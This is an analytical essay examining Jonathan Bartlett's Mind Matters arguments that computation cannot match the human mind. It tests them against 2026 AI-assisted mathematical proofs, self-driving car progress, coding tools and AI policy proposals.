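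Ewert thinks algorithms are limited in what they can create. In an extract from his 2023 book chapter in Mind Matters' *Programmer* (2024), he calls a program that answers some halting questions a "partial halting detector" and argues that only a more powerful detector can produce an accurate one. If so, people can never build an AI that matches them, an AI can never build a better AI, and evolution could not have produced the human mind. Ewert therefore traces the mind's origin to a non-computational intelligence, which resembles the oracle that Bartlett places within the mind itself.

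A simple example challenges Ewert's rule. A detector could run any program for 1,000 steps, report "halts" if the program stops, and otherwise give no answer. Its reports would always be accurate. It could also print a copy of itself with a 2,000-step limit, which would answer more questions just as accurately. Ewert might count everything the first detector can eventually produce as part of its power. But then any improved AI that an AI could build would already count as part of the first one's power, and the rule would no longer exclude runaway improvement.

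If Ewert is right that an algorithm can account for human problem-solving, Bartlett's oracle is not needed to explain the mind itself. Ewert says recent progress in AI has impressed him but fits his prediction that AI will not surpass human intelligence.

### Open problems solved with AI in 2026

Bartlett treats people's ability to solve long-open problems as a sign of something beyond computation. In 2026, computer programs began solving such problems in large numbers.

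The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Like Fermat's theorem, it is equivalent to a halting question. In 2002 the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias showed that the hypothesis is true exactly when every whole number n above 1 passes a certain test. Add up the numbers that divide n, including n itself. The total must be less than

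```
H + eᴴ × ln(H),   where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n
```

The divisors of 12 add up to 28 and the limit is about 28.32, so 12 only just passes. A program can test 2, 3, 4 and so on, and stop at the first failure. The program runs forever if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found "working with Claude", the company's AI model (quoted in Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). He released it as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The next day *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a post on the Lean community blog, certified that the proof was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checking programs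 had accepted the proof.

The result is one of many recent ones. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AIs, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months. The Riemann hypothesis is an especially good test of the halting argument because the search for a counterexample never stops. Finding a counterexample is often easier than proving there is none, because a blind search will eventually find one if it exists, whereas searching alone cannot prove that the search would go on forever.

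These systems run on ordinary computers, so a Turing machine could do everything they do. If solving such problems required an oracle, the systems could not have solved them. People may still have an oracle, but their success with open problems is no longer a good reason to think so.

Bartlett's best reply is that people supplied what the machines needed, including the axioms, the mathematics in the training data and, for the Riemann hypothesis, expert guidance. The last point has some force. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) stresses that Alpöge guided the work over several months and doubts that current AI could have done it alone. Bartlett could therefore attribute the oracle's contribution to Alpöge.

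Other results needed much less help. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) repeats *Quanta Magazine*'s contrast between Alpöge's months of work and the hundreds of results the AI company OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. In August, Claude had improved on a partial result about the Riemann hypothesis. *Scientific American* reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 other copies of itself do the checking, while the people involved did little more than encourage it. Anthropic describes the result as an unintended by-product of a request to work on the hypothesis itself.

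The argument cannot be defended by pointing to a program's training data either, because human mathematicians also learn from textbooks and other people's proofs. If a program can start from existing mathematics and settle an open question, then no oracle is needed to explain how a person does the same from a similar starting point. The claim that earlier mathematicians used an oracle to write the textbooks would need its own evidence.

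Axioms give Bartlett a stronger basis for his argument. Any fixed, reliable set of axioms that a computer can check proofs from must leave some halting questions unanswered, because otherwise a program could solve the halting problem by listing all the proofs. Someone who could keep adding axioms forever without choosing a false one might therefore outdo every algorithm.

The Riemann proof did not require this ability. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. People also make mistakes when they choose axioms. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years trying to base arithmetic on a set of axioms, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him to point out that they led to a contradiction.

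## Writing about AI for the Bradley Center, since 2018

By September 2018 Bartlett was writing about AI for Mind Matters, where most of his public forecasts about the technology appeared. The Walter Bradley Center assumes that humans are exceptional, and its mission statement commits it to exploring AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism". Bartlett tries to argue for that assumption with his oracle model of the mind.

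The author note beneath Mind Matters' *Will AI Replace Developers?* (2024) lists Bartlett as a Senior Fellow of the centre and a senior software engineer at McElroy Manufacturing, where he writes software for tablet-controlled machines. His 2018 articles identify him only as the Blyth Institute's Research and Education Director, so the fellowship probably came later. His commentary draws far more on software engineering than on AI research.

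Bartlett's newest article on the site is about opinion polls and is listed just above one on the CrowdStrike computer outage of July 2024. No later article of his on AI has turned up, so his forecasts predate the advances of 2025 and 2026.

The centre's director, Robert Marks, helped develop the measure that Bartlett uses in biology. For the end of 2020, he hosted Bartlett and Eric Holloway in two podcast countdowns, the "Dirty Dozen" of overhyped AI stories and the ten "Smash Hits". According to Mind Matters, they judged success by whether a technology worked in practice, made money, won over the US military or changed lives. They ranked machine translation tenth among the hits because they thought it worked well when someone reviewed the result. Self-driving cars appeared in both countdowns.

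### Why Bartlett expected driverless cars to stay within limits

In *Daimler, Waymo, and GM Make Big Gains in Level 4 Self-Driving* (Mind Matters, 2020), Bartlett describes the levels that the engineering society SAE uses to classify self-driving cars.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controls speed or steering | Drives and supervises |
| 2 | Controls both | Stays fully alert |
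| 3 | Drives itself in some conditions | Takes over on request |
| 4 | Drives itself within set places or conditions | Nothing, within those limits |
| 5 | Drives itself anywhere | Chooses the destination |

In *Self-driving vehicles are just around the corner* (Mind Matters, 2018), Bartlett argues that the step from Level 4 to Level 5 is vastly harder than all the others combined. A Level 5 car has to handle every driving situation, recognise which one it is in, notice when that changes and manage the transition.

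He doubts that anyone can list the situations in advance. In one of his first jobs he programmed a shipping calculator, and a clerk assured him that he had all the rules. The day before the launch he learned that the clerk knew the rules for only one area and that other employees handled the rest. Bartlett now assumes at least twice as many troublesome cases as the experts can name. Most automated systems pass the odd cases to a person, which a Level 5 car cannot do.

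The other part of his argument concerns the number of transitions between situations. Two situations, such as motorways and city streets, have two transitions between them, one in each direction. Three situations have six, four have twelve, and n have n² − n. Bartlett concludes that each new situation makes the project "an order of magnitude more difficult".

His formula does not support that, and the shipping clerk example is a better argument. Adding a situation to n existing ones creates 2n new transitions, so an eleventh raises the total from 90 to 110, an increase of 22%. He also assumes that programmers write code for each transition. A company can instead train a neural network on recorded driving without listing the situations, although the car may still encounter something the training did not prepare the network for.

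In 2018 Bartlett said the hurdle might not be insurmountable. But in January 2021, in Mind Matters' *#8 AI 2020 Smash Hit*, he told Marks that full Level 5 would probably never arrive. He called Level 4 "an engineering project" because it has a defined scope, and Level 5 "a philosophy project" because it needs machines that think like people and can take part in social life with them.

Under SAE's definition, a Level 5 car only has to cope wherever a typically skilled human driver reasonably could, and it may stop for a blizzard or a flooded road. The two levels therefore differ in how far their limits extend, and a company that keeps extending them is approaching Level 5 by engineering. Bartlett could answer that the last few situations, such as a crowd of drivers improvising an extra lane, require a human grasp of what other people intend. That may be true, but it has to be tested on the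 road because philosophy can't settle it.

### How the driving forecasts turned out

Bartlett's clearest prediction, in Mind Matters' *Self-Driving Cars* (2020), was that companies aiming directly for Level 5 would lose and those with "an ever-expanding Level 4" would win. He contrasted Tesla, which told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times, with Google's sister company Waymo, which told passengers to keep theirs off.

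Bartlett was right about Waymo. TidBITS's *Waymo robotaxis offer a glimpse of the future of driving* (2025) describes two driverless trips in San Francisco that cost $11 and $17, about what Uber or Lyft would have charged. By the end of 2025, Waymo was also carrying paying passengers in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Tesla also began with a limited area, in Austin, when it launched its robotaxis in 2025.

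But choosing Level 4 did not guarantee success. Bartlett's November 2020 article praised General Motors alongside Waymo, but California expelled GM's driverless division, Cruise, over safety in 2023. GM later closed Cruise, and Ford closed its own venture, Argo. A commenter in *Waymo self-driving cars*, a thread on an investors' forum, says only Waymo and Tesla are still meaningful competitors. Bartlett covered Cruise's expulsion at the time and attributed Waymo's survival to its emphasis on safety.

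He also overstated the need to change the roads. Bartlett (2019) recommended "virtual rails", and his favourite early example was Daimler's automated car park in Stuttgart, where sensors in the building helped guide the cars. He thought the biggest obstacle to Level 5 was that roads are built for humans, and he called it a category mistake to expect machines to act like humans. Waymo relies on detailed maps, but its cars carry their own sensors and share ordinary streets with human drivers.

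The forecast about Level 5 has not been settled. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's AI work, said in a 2025 interview quoted in *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem* that self-driving on such a scale that people no longer need a driving licence was "not near yet".

### The people behind the software

One of Bartlett's earliest pieces, *“Artificial” Artificial Intelligence* (Mind Matters, 2018), is about products that only look automatic. He imagines a program that sorts thousands of photographs into people, animals, plants and buildings. Opening and moving the files is easy, but deciding what each picture shows is hard. So the developer has the program send that question to a person over the internet and wait for the answer, while the customer sees only the sorted folders.

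Amazon sells this kind of labour through Mechanical Turk, named after an eighteenth-century chess "automaton" with a human player hidden inside. Bartlett's examples include apps that scan business cards, transcribe speech and tag photos. He sees nothing wrong with the method itself, since a good product gives people and computers the tasks that suit them. But he raises the question of pay, citing a study of 2,676 Mechanical Turk workers who earned a median of about $2 an hour.

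Bartlett was right that companies hid human work behind software, but he underrated the software. He wrote that no AI system came close to identifying the subject of a photo well, citing a 2012 result as evidence. By 2015 the best programs in the ImageNet competition, which sorted photos into 1,000 categories, had a lower error rate than a human tester.

He made a similar mistake about ChatGPT. Soon after its release in November 2022, Bartlett compared articles by Mind Matters writers with the output of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. He left ChatGPT out because, he said, there was "a lot of evidence" that it had a human in the loop. People had written and ranked sample answers during ChatGPT's training, but they were not answering users' questions. Bartlett had described the human contribution to AI more accurately in a 2018 article about how the public supplies AI companies with free training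 data.

He also predicted that ChatGPT would not replace Google, because a search engine eventually leads to pages written by real people, while a chatbot shows its users only what the algorithm generates. When he asked GPT-3 for sources, it gave him invented ones with fake web addresses. His contrast was fair at the time, but the two have become much more alike since 2024, as ChatGPT can now search the web and link to what it finds, and Google puts AI-written summaries above many of its results.

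### The case against a universal algorithm

In *The Search for the Universal Algorithm Continues* (Mind Matters, 2021), Bartlett discusses the AI company DeepMind's attempt to build a system that could generate any algorithm. He compares this to the search for a perpetual motion machine. He says computers can very quickly produce theorems, which follow from starting assumptions called axioms, but cannot produce the axioms themselves. Each axiom that people add makes a new set of solutions possible, and then machine learning stops making progress until they add another.

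He relies mainly on a family of results called the No Free Lunch theorems. Suppose a program sees the digits 0 1 0 1 0 and has to predict the next one. If every possible sequence is equally likely, the next digit is as likely to be 0 as 1, so a program that continues the pattern does no better on average than one that breaks it. Nautilus' *The fundamental limits of machine learning* explains the general result, which the computer scientist David Wolpert proved in 1996. For every pattern a learner is good at learning, there is another it would be terrible at learning.

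The theorem is correct, but it gives equal weight to every possible world, including vast numbers with no order in them. A learner only has to do well in our world, where patterns often continue. Bartlett also cites a 2017 paper by George Montañez showing that few search problems favour any particular algorithm. The same reply applies, because the problems people care about may be among those few. Human learners are also subject to this mathematics, yet they learn subjects such as French and physics.

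A computer can easily produce axioms, because a program can print every possible statement in a formal language. The hard part is choosing statements that are true and useful. Bartlett needs to show that people have a way of choosing that no program could match, so his argument again depends on his oracle.

Since 2021, general-purpose models have learned to write software, translate and prove new theorems. Bartlett could reply, largely correctly, that people supplied the ideas behind each advance, but then his "wall" means only that progress takes research. A model can also fall well short of universality and still remove the world's need for programmers, which he saw as the prize for finding a universal algorithm.

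### What developers are for

Bartlett answers that threat with a story about a marketing employee he calls Frank. Frank bypassed his company's software team and built an application with a "no code" tool, which lets people make software without writing code. The government of Singapore then contacted the company, because anyone with a little technical knowledge could query the application for the personal information of all its users. The tool had worked as designed, but Frank had not understood the consequences of his choices, and nothing on his screen showed them.

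Bartlett concludes that a developer's job is more about negotiating a specification than turning it into code. A developer asks what a feature will cost to maintain, whether it conflicts with others and how users might abuse it. Bartlett says his job is safe even if AI learns to write software from "a complete and precise specification", because no one has ever given him one.

A project from 2026 came close to providing one. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. In a port like this, the old program already determines almost everything the new one has to do. People still had to decide that the move was worthwhile and oversee it.

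The port therefore doesn't contradict Bartlett's description of the job, but if one supervisor can do work that used to occupy a team, a company may need fewer developers, even though it still needs some. *Software development is becoming a hybrid human AI collaboration* (2026) supports his view of which skills will matter, quoting the judgement that reasoning and an understanding of a program's architecture are "becoming comparatively more important" as AI takes over the recall of syntax.

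Negotiating may not remain a human job either. A manager can put each of Bartlett's questions to a model that has been given all the code, and a coding assistant might have warned Frank about the leak even though he didn't know to ask. People's strongest advantage is knowledge that nobody has written down, like the shipping rules in the other areas.

### Responsibility, labels and copyright

Bartlett's views on policy are based on the principle that a machine cannot take the blame. His Mind Matters article *The Need for Accountability in AI-Generated Content* (2023) discusses the technology site CNET, which had to correct 41 of its 77 AI-generated articles. One gave the yearly interest on $10,000 at 3% as $10,300 instead of $300. Bartlett wants each publisher to name an individual, usually the editor, who answers for such mistakes, and he rules out committees. Being named would give that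 person a reason to check the articles, but an editor with too many to read could become a scapegoat for the company.

Bartlett holds the driver of a car responsible up to Level 3 automation, but the manufacturer responsible at Level 4, since nobody in the car is driving. He therefore objected when Elon Musk, as Mind Matters summarises it, hoped to blame Tesla's customers for self-driving mishaps in car parks. He also criticised Florida's legislation on driverless cars as fuzzy about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

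Mind Matters' *Framework for AI Legislation* (2024) contains his fullest proposals. It would require all AI-generated content to carry a visible mark and a hidden tag showing whether a person or company vouches for it. Readers would know when to be sceptical, search engines could filter the material out, and AI developers could avoid training new models on the output of old ones. The US Federal Trade Commission would fine those who failed to comply.

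Governments have since moved in this direction. AI Frontiers reported in August 2026 that new EU and California laws require AI companies to label their media output. The EU's AI Act exempts AI-written text on matters of public interest from disclosure if a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility, whereas Bartlett would keep the label and add the responsible person's name. He also thinks labels would make it useless to run large numbers of fake political accounts, but the people running them would presumably leave the labels off.

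Bartlett is undecided on copyright. He regards an AI model as in some sense a derivative work of its training material, but anyone may lawfully read public material and learn from it, so he places the answer "somewhere in the middle". He wants legislators to draw the line because he expects the courts to favour whoever can afford the better lawyers. The EFF, a digital rights group, worries instead that a law requiring licences would favour the largest companies, since only they could pay for millions of works.

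Courts have meanwhile begun to set limits on training AI with copyrighted material. In 2025 a US judge ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had trained its AI on Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing search engine. In Transformer's *The AI copyright question has no easy answers*, the legal scholar Andrés Guadamuz expects future cases to depend on whether training transforms the original material or produces a direct substitute for it.

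None of Bartlett's proposals would limit how powerful AI becomes. He is suspicious of Musk's call for an "AI pause" and of requests for regulation from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, because he believes both men want to outlaw competition. He compares them to Sam Bankman-Fried, who campaigned for cryptocurrency regulation while stealing billions from customers. Such a motive would be a reason to read their proposals carefully, but it would not show that a pause is wrong. The accusation also fits Musk poorly, since he had no leading AI model when he signed the pause letter in March 2023. Academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it too.

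The letter warned that people might lose control of AI. Bartlett's article discusses the motives behind such calls but not that danger. He has made no known statement on superintelligence, human extinction or alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). His belief that computers lack something human minds have does not show what he would say about these subjects, because a system might do enormous damage without having what he thinks computers lack.
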